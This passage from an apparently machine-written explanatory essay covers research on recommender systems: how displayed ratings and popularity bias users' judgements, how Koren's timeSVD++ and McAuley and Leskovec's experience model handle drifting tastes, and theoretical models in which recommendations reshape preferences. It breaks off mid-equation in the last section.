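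Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*, asked Chinese students to rate 280 faces on an eight-point scale and showed them a made-up average attributed to 200 other students after each one. Separate groups rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the made-up averages after one and three days, but the researchers found no such effect after seven days or three months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the design accounted for the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the middle, which could otherwise be mistaken for conformity.

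An effect that outlasts the laboratory visit but disappears within a week is unlikely to be mere politeness, but it is not much of a change in taste. However, the students saw each group average only once, whereas a chart keeps a song's popularity in view for weeks. A chart also gets people to play the song again, which may make them like it more through the exposure effect. None of these experiments separates the influence of seeing a song's popularity from that of hearing it repeatedly.

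### Ratings that the system displays

A recommender often shows its predicted rating beside an item, for example as a number of stars. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number seen beforehand. A displayed prediction could anchor a user's judgement even if the user knows nothing about other people's opinions.

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether displayed predictions influence users' ratings on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. Members re-rated films while the site showed them predictions, some of which the researchers had altered. Their ratings tended to move towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate. However, members could detect when a system was manipulating its predictions, so a service that inflates them may get higher ratings for a while but lose its users' trust.

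When people rate an old film again, they may remember it only vaguely, and a displayed number can then influence their rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, reduced this problem in two of their three laboratory experiments by asking viewers to rate a television programme immediately after watching it. The displayed predictions still influenced the ratings. The size of the effect depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. It also grew in proportion to the distortion, so a prediction two stars too high had about twice the effect of a prediction one star too high.

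These experiments don't show whether a viewer who sees a 4.5-star rating enjoys the programme more, or has the same experience but is less sure whether to rate it a three or a four. Anchoring on the rating scale could explain the results by itself, so they are weak evidence of a change in enjoyment. They are better evidence about the quality of a recommender's data, because the recommender receives the rating in either case.

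The way a predicted rating is displayed affects how much it biases people's own ratings. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes later experiments with jokes, in which the researchers shifted the system's real predictions by one star and measured how far each participant's rating departed from the unaltered prediction. Bockstedt told Emory Business, in *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, that precise numbers and percentages produced the strongest bias. Graphic displays, such as a thumbs-up or stars without a figure, produced considerably less.

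An experiment on a live website found a related effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review, describes how Muchnik and co-workers randomly gave some of more than 100,000 new comments an extra positive vote, gave others a negative one, and left the rest alone. Later readers were more likely to vote for a comment that had started with a positive vote. Comments that started with a negative vote attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones, and their final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Readers seem to have corrected the random negative votes more readily than the positive ones.

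### What gets into the profile

Suppose Joe would give a film 3 stars if he saw no prediction, but the site shows him a prediction of 4.5. If his rating moves a quarter of the way towards the prediction (an invented figure), he gives the film about 3.4. The system then registers an error of 1.1 stars instead of 1.5, so it makes only three quarters of the correction that his taste vector needs. It also appears more accurate than it is, because its predictions influenced the ratings used to measure its accuracy. Cosley and colleagues point out that such ratings may also be less useful for recommending films to other people, which is what collaborative filtering uses them for.

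Download counts distort a profile in a different way. Suppose 40% of listeners would download either of two songs after playing it. If 300 people play the one at the top of the menu and 50 play the one at the bottom, the songs get 120 and 20 downloads. A system that measures liking by downloads will treat the first as six times as popular, though listeners liked both equally. In matrix factorisation, much of this difference goes into the item's offset for general popularity. In Music Lab, the same song would have had a different offset in each world.

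The taste vectors can also be inaccurate. Two people who visit a site in the same week see the same songs at the top, and they may download several of them even if their tastes have little in common. A system that matches users with similar records can then treat the overlap as shared taste and recommend each person's other favourites to the other.

A service can correct for some of this if it records what was on the screen and what each person played. Dividing downloads by plays gives 40% for both songs in the example. The correction is imperfect because the few people who scroll down to an obscure song may be those most likely to enjoy it. But without these records, the service can't tell a change in taste from a change in its own display. If a user's downloads move from folk to metal over a year, the user may have grown to love metal, or the service may have been listing metal at the top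 of the page.

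## Netflix ratings and beer reviews: modelling tastes that drift

A recommender can keep a user's whole history and still allow for changing tastes if it uses the dates. Researchers could try this with data from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system, Cinematch. Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings that about 480,000 customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren, a member of the winning team, describes how he modelled time in these data in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009).

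The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Because errors are squared, one large miss raises it more than several small ones. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514 stars, and the winners reached 0.8554 after almost three years, according to a 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so a model that handled change well could score better.

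### What changed in the Netflix data

The average Netflix rating jumped in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren found a similar jump among customers who had been rating since before 2003, so an influx of newcomers who were easier to please cannot fully explain it. He then split his model's predictions into a baseline, made up of the overall average and the offsets, and the match between a customer's taste and the film. The match began to rise steadily in early 2004, which suggests that Netflix was getting better at helping customers find films that suited them. The baseline jumped once, at about the same time, possibly because customers had started to use the stars differently. Koren guesses that they may have done so because Netflix changed the labels beside the stars.

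Ratings also rose with the age of the film. The match between customer and film kept improving as films aged, but the films' offsets stopped rising among those that customers had first rated at least 1,500 days earlier, which suggests that older films weren't simply better. Koren concludes that people will watch a new release even if it doesn't quite suit their taste, but choose older films more carefully. Both trends could raise ratings without any change in people's tastes.

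Individual customers' ratings drifted too. A fan of psychological thrillers might turn to crime dramas, but ratings could also drift because a customer began using the star scale differently or because several people shared an account. Koren noticed that the ratings a customer gave on one day tended to cluster around a single value. This could reflect the customer's mood, the influence of each rating on the next, or a different person using the account.

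### Why old ratings are still useful

Koren's predictions were best when he gave old ratings as much weight as new ones, although discounting or dropping old ratings is the obvious way to follow a changing taste. He tried a range of decay rates on both matrix factorisation and a neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the same customer's ratings of related films. Predictions improved as he slowed the decay.

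Old ratings remain useful partly because much of a person's old taste persists, and partly because a rating is evidence about films as well as about the person. If a customer gave *Vertigo* and *Rear Window* five stars in the same week of 2001, that suggests the two films appeal to the same people. This evidence is just as useful in 2005, even if she has since gone off Hitchcock. Discarding her old ratings would make the system slightly worse for everyone else.

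Koren's neighbourhood model treats old ratings differently when it predicts a rating and when it learns which films are related. To predict a customer's rating for a film today, it multiplies the influence of each earlier rating by $e^{-\beta_u \Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the rating's age in days and $\beta_u$ is that customer's own rate of drift. With $\beta_u$ at 0.001, a year-old rating keeps 69% of its influence and a five-year-old rating keeps 16%. But when the model learns which films are related, it gives errors on old and new ratings equal weight. These changes, together with offsets that vary over time, cut the model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

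### How timeSVD++ works

Koren's other model, timeSVD++, adds dates to matrix factorisation. It builds on SVD++, a version of factorisation that also treats a customer's choice of which films to rate as a clue to taste. The prediction for a date $t$ is

$$\hat{r}_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i \cdot \Big(p_u(t) + |R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in R(u)} y_j\Big)$$

The film's offset $b_i$, the user's offset $b_u$ and the user's taste vector $p_u$ now depend on the date. $R(u)$ is the set of films the user has rated, $|R(u)|$ is the number of them, and $y_j$ is a second vector for each film, which goes into the profile of everyone who rated it. The film's main vector $q_i$ stays fixed, because Koren expects people to change and films not to. The parts that vary are

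$$b_i(t) = b_i + b_{i,\mathrm{Bin}(t)}$$

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + p_{uk,t}$$

A film's popularity changes slowly, so the model divides the six years into 30 periods of about ten weeks and adjusts each film's offset once per period. A user's offset has a permanent value, a slope $\alpha_u$ for gradual drift, and a separate adjustment for each day the user rated anything (40 days on average). Each number $k$ in the user's taste vector has the same three parts.

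The function $\mathrm{dev}_u(t)$ measures how far a date is from the middle of the user's history:

$$\mathrm{dev}_u(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t - \bar{t}_u)\,|t - \bar{t}_u|^{0.4}$$

Here $\bar{t}_u$ is the average date of the user's ratings. Koren chose the power 0.4 by testing which value predicted best. This power makes the trend flatten out away from the average date, so the deviation is 4 at 32 days and only 16 at 1,024 days.

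These terms can handle the woman who used to find crime dramas dreary and now loves them. Suppose she gave her five ratings of 2.5 1,024 days before the middle of her history and her five ratings of 4.5 1,024 days after it. Her baseline is still 3.5. If her number for crime has a permanent value of 0 and a slope of 1/16, it was −1 in the early period and is +1 in the late one. For films that score 1 on that attribute, the model then correctly predicts 2.5 and 4.5. In practice the penalty on large numbers would shrink the slope somewhat.

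The daily adjustments help prediction by accounting for temporary shifts in past ratings. If Joe rated ten films on a cheerful Sunday and gave each an extra half star, the adjustment for that day can absorb the difference, leaving his permanent offset unchanged. The model sets the adjustments to zero for new dates, since nobody can estimate one for a day that hasn't happened.

### How much of the gain came from taste

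Koren built up the models step by step, and their errors on the test ratings show where dates helped.

| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Offsets only, no dates | 0.9799 |
| Film offsets vary by period | 0.9771 |
| User offsets also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| User offsets also vary by day | 0.9605 |
| Users' response to a film's popularity also varies | 0.9555 |
| Plain matrix factorisation, 200 attributes | 0.9009 |
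| SVD++, 200 attributes | 0.8911 |
| timeSVD++, 200 attributes | 0.8799 |

The models in the first five rows have no taste vectors, so they would recommend much the same films to everyone. Even so, the best of them comes close to Cinematch's accuracy.

Adding dates to SVD++ reduced the error by 0.0112, or about 2.5% of the mean squared error. This is more than SVD++ gained over plain factorisation, and Koren argues that even small improvements can noticeably change the few films at the top of a customer's list. With 10 attributes, timeSVD++ is more accurate than plain factorisation with 200. Koren and Bell point out that the time terms greatly increase the number of values the software has to estimate, so this isn't quite a comparison between a small model and a large one.

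Measuring how much of the 0.0112 came from changing taste would require a version with moving offsets and a fixed taste vector, which Koren doesn't report in the 2009 paper. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) reports a version in which taste vectors drift gradually but have no daily adjustments, and its error with 200 attributes is 0.8814. The daily taste adjustments seem to reduce the error by about 0.0015, though the offsets in the two versions also differ slightly. That leaves about 0.0097 for moving offsets and gradual changes in taste together.

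The offsets probably account for much of the improvement. In the models without taste vectors, time terms reduced the error by 0.0244, and about half of that came from the daily user offsets, which more likely reflect a change of mood or viewer than a change of taste. But such gains overlap, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the share due to taste. Even the missing comparison would leave some doubt, because a user's offset may rise when the person comes to enjoy films more in general, and a taste vector may move because someone else is using the account.

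Koren's teammates found another effect that could be mistaken for a change in taste. The number of ratings a customer gave in a day was a strong clue to how high those ratings were, and adding it to the best of the offset-only models cut the error from 0.9555 to 0.9278. Koren suspects that people who rate in bulk are recalling films they saw long ago. Those who loved a popular film would remember it and give it five stars, while those who disliked it would have forgotten it and left it unrated. The film's average rating would then be higher among bulk ratings, even though no one likes it more than before. Most of the benefit disappeared once the model included taste vectors, which already indicate who is likely to have loved the film.

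### Five levels of experience

timeSVD++ ties films to the calendar and estimates each customer's trend mainly from that customer's own ratings. But many people may go through the same change at different times. Someone who took up wine in 2003 and someone who took it up in 2010 might both start with sweet whites and move on to drier ones. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, built a recommender around this possibility. They give the example of the film *Seven Samurai*, which a fan of action films might not enjoy yet but might enjoy after seeing many more films.

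Their model has five levels of experience, with a separate factorisation recommender for each. If $e$ is the user's level when they wrote a review, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu(e) + b_u(e) + b_i(e) + q_i(e) \cdot p_u(e)$$

A user's level can stay the same or rise but never fall. Users can start at any level and don't have to reach the top. A penalty keeps the recommenders for neighbouring levels similar, so that predictions don't change abruptly when a user moves up.

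Nobody tells the software who is experienced. It starts with provisional levels and fits the five recommenders to them. Then it goes back to each user and finds the path through the levels that would have predicted that person's ratings best. It repeats the two steps until the levels stop changing. Here are invented squared errors for a user with four reviews and only two levels:

| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 |
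|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at level 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Error at level 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Choosing the level with the smaller error at each review gives the path 1, 2, 1, 2, which isn't allowed because the user would become less experienced at review 3. The best permitted path is 1, 2, 2, 2, with a total error of 0.7, so the software moves this user to level 2 at the second review.

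"Experience" is therefore a name for a value that the software infers from ratings and that only increases. McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge that calling it experience is an interpretation. No one tested level-5 reviewers' knowledge of beer, such as whether they could tell a stout from a porter.

They tested the model on 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. The table gives the mean squared error on users' most recent reviews, with all ratings converted to a five-point scale. The middle model also has five stages, but all of a site's users move through them at the same time.

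| Source of reviews | Number of reviews | No change | Site changes | Each user changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | 1.6 million | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| RateBeer | 2.9 million | 0.496 | 0.458 | 0.406 |
| Amazon fine foods | 0.6 million | 1.582 | 1.529 | 1.475 |
| Amazon films | 7.9 million | 1.379 | 1.371 | 1.051 |
| CellarTracker (wine) | 2.0 million | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Personal levels reduced the error by an average of 14% compared with the standard recommender and 10% compared with site-wide stages. On a random sample of reviews, the reductions were 17% and 13%. The random sample is an easier test of change over time because the software gives each test review the level of the nearest training review, which may have been written later.

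As with Netflix, only part of the gain is due to taste. Each user's offset also varies with experience level, so the model can follow someone who just becomes a harsher judge. The largest improvement was on Amazon films, where many users wrote only a few reviews. McAuley and Leskovec explain that a recommender can do little for such users beyond estimating offsets, which differ a lot between novices and experienced reviewers.

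### What experienced beer drinkers like

Hops make beer bitter, and the top-rated beers on RateBeer tend to be very hoppy. To find acquired tastes, McAuley and Leskovec compared each beer's offset at experience level 5 with its offset at level 1. Experienced reviewers rated almost all strong ales higher than novices did and almost all lagers lower, by up to half a star for individual beers.

Novices and experienced reviewers differ much less in their average ratings of whole styles. On BeerAdvocate, novices rated low-alcohol beer 0.42 points below average, and experienced reviewers rated it 0.53 below. Novices rated gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, 0.16 above average, and experienced reviewers rated it 0.22 above.

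In both cases the two groups are on the same side of the average, and this holds for nearly everything in the data. Both groups rate Bud Light below average, but experienced reviewers like it least. The groups fall on opposite sides of the average for a few styles, such as unblended lambic, another sour Belgian beer, but it only goes from 0.02 below average to 0.03 above. McAuley and Leskovec also checked whether novices give everything a middling score. They found no significant difference between the groups in average rating, or in how widely each user's ratings were spread.

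So the model gives little evidence of beers that beginners dislike and veterans love. The acquired tastes it finds are mostly for beers that beginners already rate above average, which an ordinary list of popular beers would show them anyway. This weakens the case that a fixed profile hides things people would come to enjoy, but doesn't refute it, because an average can conceal a minority of novices who hated their first hoppy ale and later came to love it. Also, people who join a beer-rating site have probably already got past any initial dislike of bitterness.

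### Whether drinkers change or drop out

Some users start at a high level and others leave before reaching level 5, so the level-1 and level-5 reviews come partly from different people. Suppose 100 people join a site, and half would rate India pale ales at 4.5 and half at 3.5, for an average of 4.0. If 40 of the first group stay but only 10 of the second do, the average among those who remain is 4.3, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

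McAuley and Leskovec compared users of these sites who had stopped reviewing for at least six months with those who carried on. Both groups started with about the same experience, but those who later left gained it more slowly, and the gap appeared within the first few reviews. People may leave because their taste hasn't developed. Alternatively, people whose taste never matched that of the site's regulars may leave early, and a model that infers experience from ratings would classify them as inexperienced.

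Dropout can't easily explain the better predictions, since the standard recommender also has a vector and an offset for every user and so already allows for stable differences between people. But the five levels may work partly as five types of reviewer. McAuley and Leskovec also tried a version that moves every user through the stages on a fixed timetable, so it can't sort people into types. Its error on RateBeer was 0.477, compared with 0.496 for the standard recommender and 0.406 for the version with learned levels. On Amazon films it barely improved on the standard recommender. Some of the difference between the fixed-timetable and learned-level versions must come from people developing at different speeds, but some could come from sorting. A useful check would be a version that keeps each user at a single level for life. If it did nearly as well as the version with learned levels, most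 of the gain would not come from modelling change.

Even when people do change, the change may be in how they score rather than in their palate. McAuley and Leskovec note that newcomers have to learn a site's habits. On wine sites, for example, people score out of 100 but rarely give less than 85. They also found that experienced reviewers agree with each other more about the same product. This could be because practice teaches people to notice the same qualities, or because years of reading other people's reviews bring their scores into line.

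The model assumes for simplicity that each user reviews a product once, so it can't compare a person's old and new ratings of the same beer to test whether their taste changed. Its accuracy improves when users can move between levels, which makes some real change likely, but these results don't show how much of the half-star gap on strong ales comes from change within a person.

### From ratings to sequences

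Both timeSVD++ and the experience model require someone to decide in advance what form a change in taste can take, whether a flattening line or a climb through five levels. No one has to make that decision for a sequence model, which takes the items a person has used, in order, and predicts the next one. Engineers train it on many histories by having it predict each next item and adjusting it whenever it scores the true one too low.

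In 2016 Hidasi and co-workers did this with a recurrent neural network, which goes through the list one item at a time and updates a running summary. They were interested in shops whose visitors don't log in, where the current visit is all there is to go on. Two years later Kang and McAuley, the second of whom had co-written the beer paper, used self-attention, the mechanism at the heart of large language models. In a simplified form, it computes

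$$h = \sum_j w_j v_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i = q_i \cdot h$$

where $v_j$ is the vector of a past item, $w_j$ is its weight, and $s_i$ is the score of a candidate for the next item. The weights add up to 1, and the model works them out afresh each time from the items and their order. If someone has just finished an episode of a crime series, the crime dramas they watched last winter may get most of the weight and last night's cookery programme hardly any. The vector $h$ plays the part of the taste vector, but it lasts only until the next click. Kang and McAuley found that adding a permanent vector for each user did not improve the results.

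Sequence models suit services that learn mostly from clicks and plays and aim to respond to a click within the same visit, because engineers don't have to refit the model after each click. But these models predict what people will choose rather than how much they will like it. Researchers still use factorisation as a simple and fairly strong method for experiments.

### How much history to keep

Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Calibration*, used a form of factorisation to study what an out-of-date history does to recommendations. Their subject is calibration, which means that the mix of categories in a person's recommendations should match the mix in their tastes. Someone whose viewing is 70% action and 30% drama should get about that ratio. They measure the mismatch as

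$$MC = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of category $c$ in the person's history and $q(c)$ is its share in the recommendations. A perfect match scores 0.

In one example, a woman read spy thrillers for seven years, historical novels for the next year, and science fiction for the last two. If she read at a steady pace, her ten-year history is 70% thrillers, 10% historical novels and 20% science fiction. A list with the same proportions scores a perfect 0 against that history, even though most of the list is in genres she no longer reads. Against her last three years alone, it scores about 1.2. The usual calibration test would miss this problem because it compares the list with the full ten-year history.

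To see how much history gives the best match, Lin and colleagues trained recommenders on users' most recent records, then on progressively longer histories. They used nine weeks of records from 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese app for short videos, and eight years of records from 865 readers on the book site Goodreads. For videos, the last five days of records gave both the best calibration and the most accurate recommendations. For books, calibration was best with the last three and a half years of records, but accuracy kept rising as the history grew beyond that.

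The book result agrees with Koren's experience of discarding ratings. A thriller read nine years ago may distort the mix of genres and still help the system choose a good science fiction novel, because it adds data on which books go together. The five-day result for videos doesn't prove that people's tastes change every week, because Lin and colleagues counted a video as liked if the user watched at least 90% of it, and those records also reflect what the app was showing that week. They also call the study preliminary, and they included only very active users. On Goodreads, the heaviest readers got better-calibrated lists whatever the length of history, which Lin and colleagues attribute to steadier tastes.

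Long histories have become more important again as models have improved at choosing which parts to use. OneRec, a recommender that Kuaishou introduced in 2025, handles a user's latest few videos separately from a compressed record of up to 100,000 earlier ones. In the same year, Netflix described a large model that learns from members' full histories, and said many of its older models could use only recent history because of the cost. The code that the social network X published in January 2026 ranks posts with a model that uses the user's past likes, replies and shares. None of these systems treats taste as one unchanging average, but they still rely heavily on the long-term record. Five days of history worked best for Lin and colleagues, yet it makes sense that Kuaishou would want 100,000 videos, because a model that can give an old video almost no weight loses little by keeping it.

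### Tastes that leave no record

The time terms in timeSVD++ make "no attempt to capture future changes", as Koren puts it in the 2010 version. He thought forecasting a person's next taste would be valuable but too difficult with so little data on each customer. The model can detect that a woman has grown to like crime dramas because she kept watching them while her opinion improved. If she had stopped after the second one, her estimated liking for them would have stayed low. A sequence model can detect a new interest within a few clicks, but it too depends on the user coming across the item.

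The experience model can go a little further because it uses other people's reviews. It could estimate how a man now at level 2 would rate a gueuze if he reached level 5. McAuley and Leskovec propose using this to recommend sequences of products that would help someone become an expert. But the level-5 estimates come from people who kept drinking and reviewing beer of their own accord, so they may be a poor guide to someone who would have stuck to lager without the recommendations.

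Better accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Koren could test his predictions only on films that customers later rated, and McAuley and Leskovec only on products that people chose to review. If a model wrongly predicts that a customer would hate opera films, and he never watches one, the mistake isn't counted in its measured error.

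## Models in which recommendations change the person

timeSVD++ and the experience model track a taste as it moves, but in neither do the recommendations do anything to move it. If recommendations can change a taste, a system has to weigh what a person enjoys today against what they might enjoy after more practice.

Maya, an invented listener, gets 4.0 points of enjoyment per listen from folk, her usual genre. Her first jazz record gives her 2.5, and each later one gives 0.4 more than the last, up to a maximum of 4.7. A system that assumes fixed tastes recommends jazz once, records the 2.5 and never recommends jazz again.

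| Listen | Enjoyment of jazz | Jazz, running total | Folk, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| 11 | 4.7 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 4.7 | 133.8 | 120.0 |

Jazz is the better choice from the fifth listen, but it takes until the eleventh to make up for the dull start. After 30 listens Maya is 13.8 points ahead.

The system can't know in advance that her liking will grow. Suppose it might also stay at 2.5 for ever, and the system gives up after three listens if nothing has changed. A failed attempt then costs 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 points. If $p$ is the chance of growth, the attempt pays when

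$$13.8\,p > 4.5\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{4.5}{18.3} \approx 0.25$$

The 25% threshold is sensitive to the invented numbers. With 15 listens ahead of her, the gain from success shrinks to 3.3 points and the chance of success has to exceed 58%. With 30 listens but a ceiling of 4.2, it has to exceed 75%. In the drinks study by Dalenberg and colleagues, liking rose in about 30% of the pairs that started low, but probably not far enough to overtake a favourite. The three-listen rule also works only if ratings are steady enough to distinguish 2.5, 2.9 and 3.3 from a constant 2.5, and one bad mood could hide the difference.

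The example assumes that people like something more after listening to it. Researchers have proposed several rules for how a recommendation changes a person's taste, and the rules differ even in the direction of the change.

### Liked items pull and disliked items push

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from the same taste and item vectors as matrix factorisation. They scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The dot product of taste and item, which they call affinity, then runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. When a person with taste $p_t$ consumes an item $q_t$, the taste becomes

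$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

rescaled to length 1. The number $\eta$ stands for how impressionable the person is. If the affinity is positive, the taste moves towards the item. If it is negative, the added term points the other way and the taste moves off. The rule comes from models of political opinion, where people who agree with a message agree more after hearing it, and people who disagree dig in.

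Suppose the system shows one item over and over. Split the person's taste into a part along the item's direction and a part at right angles to it. If the affinity is $c$, the part along the item has length $c$, and the update stretches it to $(1+\eta)c$. The part at right angles stays as it was. The ratio of the two therefore shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time, and rescaling doesn't affect a ratio. After $t$ recommendations,

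$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c_t^2}}{c_t} = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-c_0^2}}{c_0}$$

With $\eta$ at 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.10, the affinity reaches 0.25 after 10 recommendations, 0.56 after 20 and 0.87 after 30. The person was almost indifferent to the item at first, but it is now nearly a perfect match. If the affinity started at −0.10, it would fall by the same amounts, reaching −0.87 after 30 recommendations.

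This makes it almost trivially easy to please people. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1. In the example, the shortfall adds up to about 18 points and then almost stops growing, however long the person stays. A better first choice would give only a one-time reduction in that total. A system that doesn't know which side of neutral the person is on can show one item for a while, add up the reactions, and switch to a contrasting item if the sum is negative. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. As Dean and Morgenstern point out, a system can succeed here while learning very little about its users, because it changes them to suit what it shows. A rising average rating would therefore look like growing insight into the users, even though it came from changing them.

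If everyone sees the same item, people who liked it at the start converge on it, and people who disliked it converge on its opposite. Personalised recommendations avoid this split because each person drifts towards an item chosen for them. But people whose tastes lie near the same item all end up at that item and lose their differences from each other, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

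Another possible goal for the system is to keep each person's taste close to where it began. Whether this is a good aim is debatable, and it is much harder to achieve than pleasing people. Always showing the item closest to a person's taste fails because, unless the match is exact, the item keeps pulling the taste away from where it began. Mixing items can work. Suppose a man's taste lies halfway between two kinds of film, 30 degrees from each. If the system picks one at random with equal probability each night, the sideways pulls cancel on average and his taste stays roughly where it was. In general, the system has to choose the probabilities so that the mixture pulls hardest in the direction of the person's original taste. The drawback within the model is that the man's affinity for each film stays at about 0.87 instead of rising towards 1.

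The proof requires a catalogue rich enough to surround the person's taste, and a person who becomes less impressionable with time. If $\eta$ stays constant, the taste never settles, because each new film shifts it. The system must also know the original taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can in principle infer it from the person's reactions if the recommended items cover every direction, but they leave noisy reactions to later work.

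All of this is mathematics and simulation, with no data on people. The drinks study offers a rough check, because under this rule people should like a drink more with each serving if they liked it to begin with. None of the study's five patterns showed this, since liking that started high either held steady or faded. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom works against their feedback loop. The rule fits the results for mild dislike better, since it often deepened.

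### Opposite advice about the same film

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) complain that computer scientists often invent such rules without checking them against psychological evidence. They write an equation for each of three effects from psychology, where $\pi_t$ is the person's taste, $v_t$ is the recommended item and $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect.

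$$\text{Exposure:}\quad \pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

$$\text{Conditioning:}\quad \pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big)$$

$$\text{Adaptation:}\quad \pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(\bar{\pi} - \pi_t)$$

Under exposure, the taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, whether or not the person likes it. Under conditioning, the change depends on the surprise $s_t$, which is the person's reaction measured against an average of their past reactions, weighted towards recent ones. A pleasant surprise moves the taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it away. (This follows the description by Curmei and colleagues, whose printed formula for $s_t$ has the sign reversed.) Under adaptation, the taste drifts back to a personal baseline $\bar{\pi}$ whatever the system does.

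Joe, who dislikes romance and likes spectacle, can serve as a test case. Give him a taste vector of (−0.6, 0.8) and show him a film that is pure romance, (1, 0), several times or in several near-identical versions. With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.1, his number for romance moves like this:

| Showings | Dean and Morgenstern's rule | Exposure rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
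| 5 | −0.77 | +0.06 |
| 10 | −0.89 | +0.44 |

A service based on the exposure model would keep showing Joe romances, even though the first few would be unpleasant for him. One based on Dean and Morgenstern's model would stop at once, because each showing makes his dislike worse. Under conditioning, the effect depends on what Joe has just watched. After a run of excellent films, a romance would be a bad surprise and make him like the genre less, but after a run of dreadful ones the same film could make him like it a little more.

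Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, a service could still lead Joe to like romance by recommending only films he already enjoys. A film that mixes romance with plenty of spectacle, say (0.6, 0.8), has an affinity of 0.28 with his taste, so he likes it and his taste moves towards everything in it, including the romance. With $\eta$ at 0.1, sixteen such films bring his number for romance above zero, after which even a pure romance attracts him.

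In the exposure equation, moving towards one item means moving away from everything else, so Joe's number for spectacle falls from 0.80 to 0.28 over those ten romances. This is an odd result, since few people would expect ten jazz records to wipe out two thirds of Maya's love of folk. The equation represents replacing one taste with another more naturally than adding a new one, though adding one is what most people would mean by coming to enjoy something new.

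Psychologists have tested the effects on people, but not the equations. For exposure, Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which repeatedly viewing pictures of products, adverts and fashion designs made people like them more. For adaptation, they cite a study in which listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and another in which happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days. Satiation would explain the song result just as well as a return to a baseline. The evidence for conditioning is the least direct. Much of it comes from animals, and the experiment closest to a recommender tested whether delivery costs and prices steer shoppers between two online shops. That experiment measured choice, not enjoyment, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that reading it as a change in preference is an extra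 assumption. They also treat seeing an item as the same as consuming it, and assume that people already have preferences about items they have never come across, which rules out preference discovery.

Curmei and colleagues then ran the equations on simulated users, with 1,000 or 5,000 items and recommenders that ranged from purely random to always picking the top-scoring item. Under exposure, a recommender that always picks the top item soon draws the user to that item, while one that picks partly at random keeps the user moving around the catalogue with fairly constant ratings. Conditioning produces a cycle in which the user likes an item, expects more of it each time, and eventually reacts slightly less well than expected. The recommender keeps serving the same item, the disappointments accumulate, and the user loses interest in almost everything until something happens to surprise them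 again. They know of no psychological study that reports such a cycle, so they offer it as a prediction that a real service could check against its ratings.

Services often judge a recommender by engagement, measured here as the average rating, and by diversity, measured here as how evenly the recommendations spread over the catalogue. If tastes are fixed, there is a known best trade-off between the two. In one simulation, Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved, so that it kept pushing the taste further that way. When exposure could change users' tastes, this recommender scored higher on both measures than the best trade-off for fixed tastes. It did so by changing its users' tastes, which neither measure would have revealed.

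In all these simulations the users take whatever comes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who can decline. Each time a person clicks, their opinion $x$, on a scale from −1 to 1, becomes a weighted average of their original opinion $x_0$, their current one and the recommendation $u$. When they skip, the recommendation drops out of the average and they drift back towards $x_0$. If the weights on the original and current opinions are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, someone who always clicks ends up at

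$$\eta' x_0 + (1-\eta')\,u, \qquad \eta' = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

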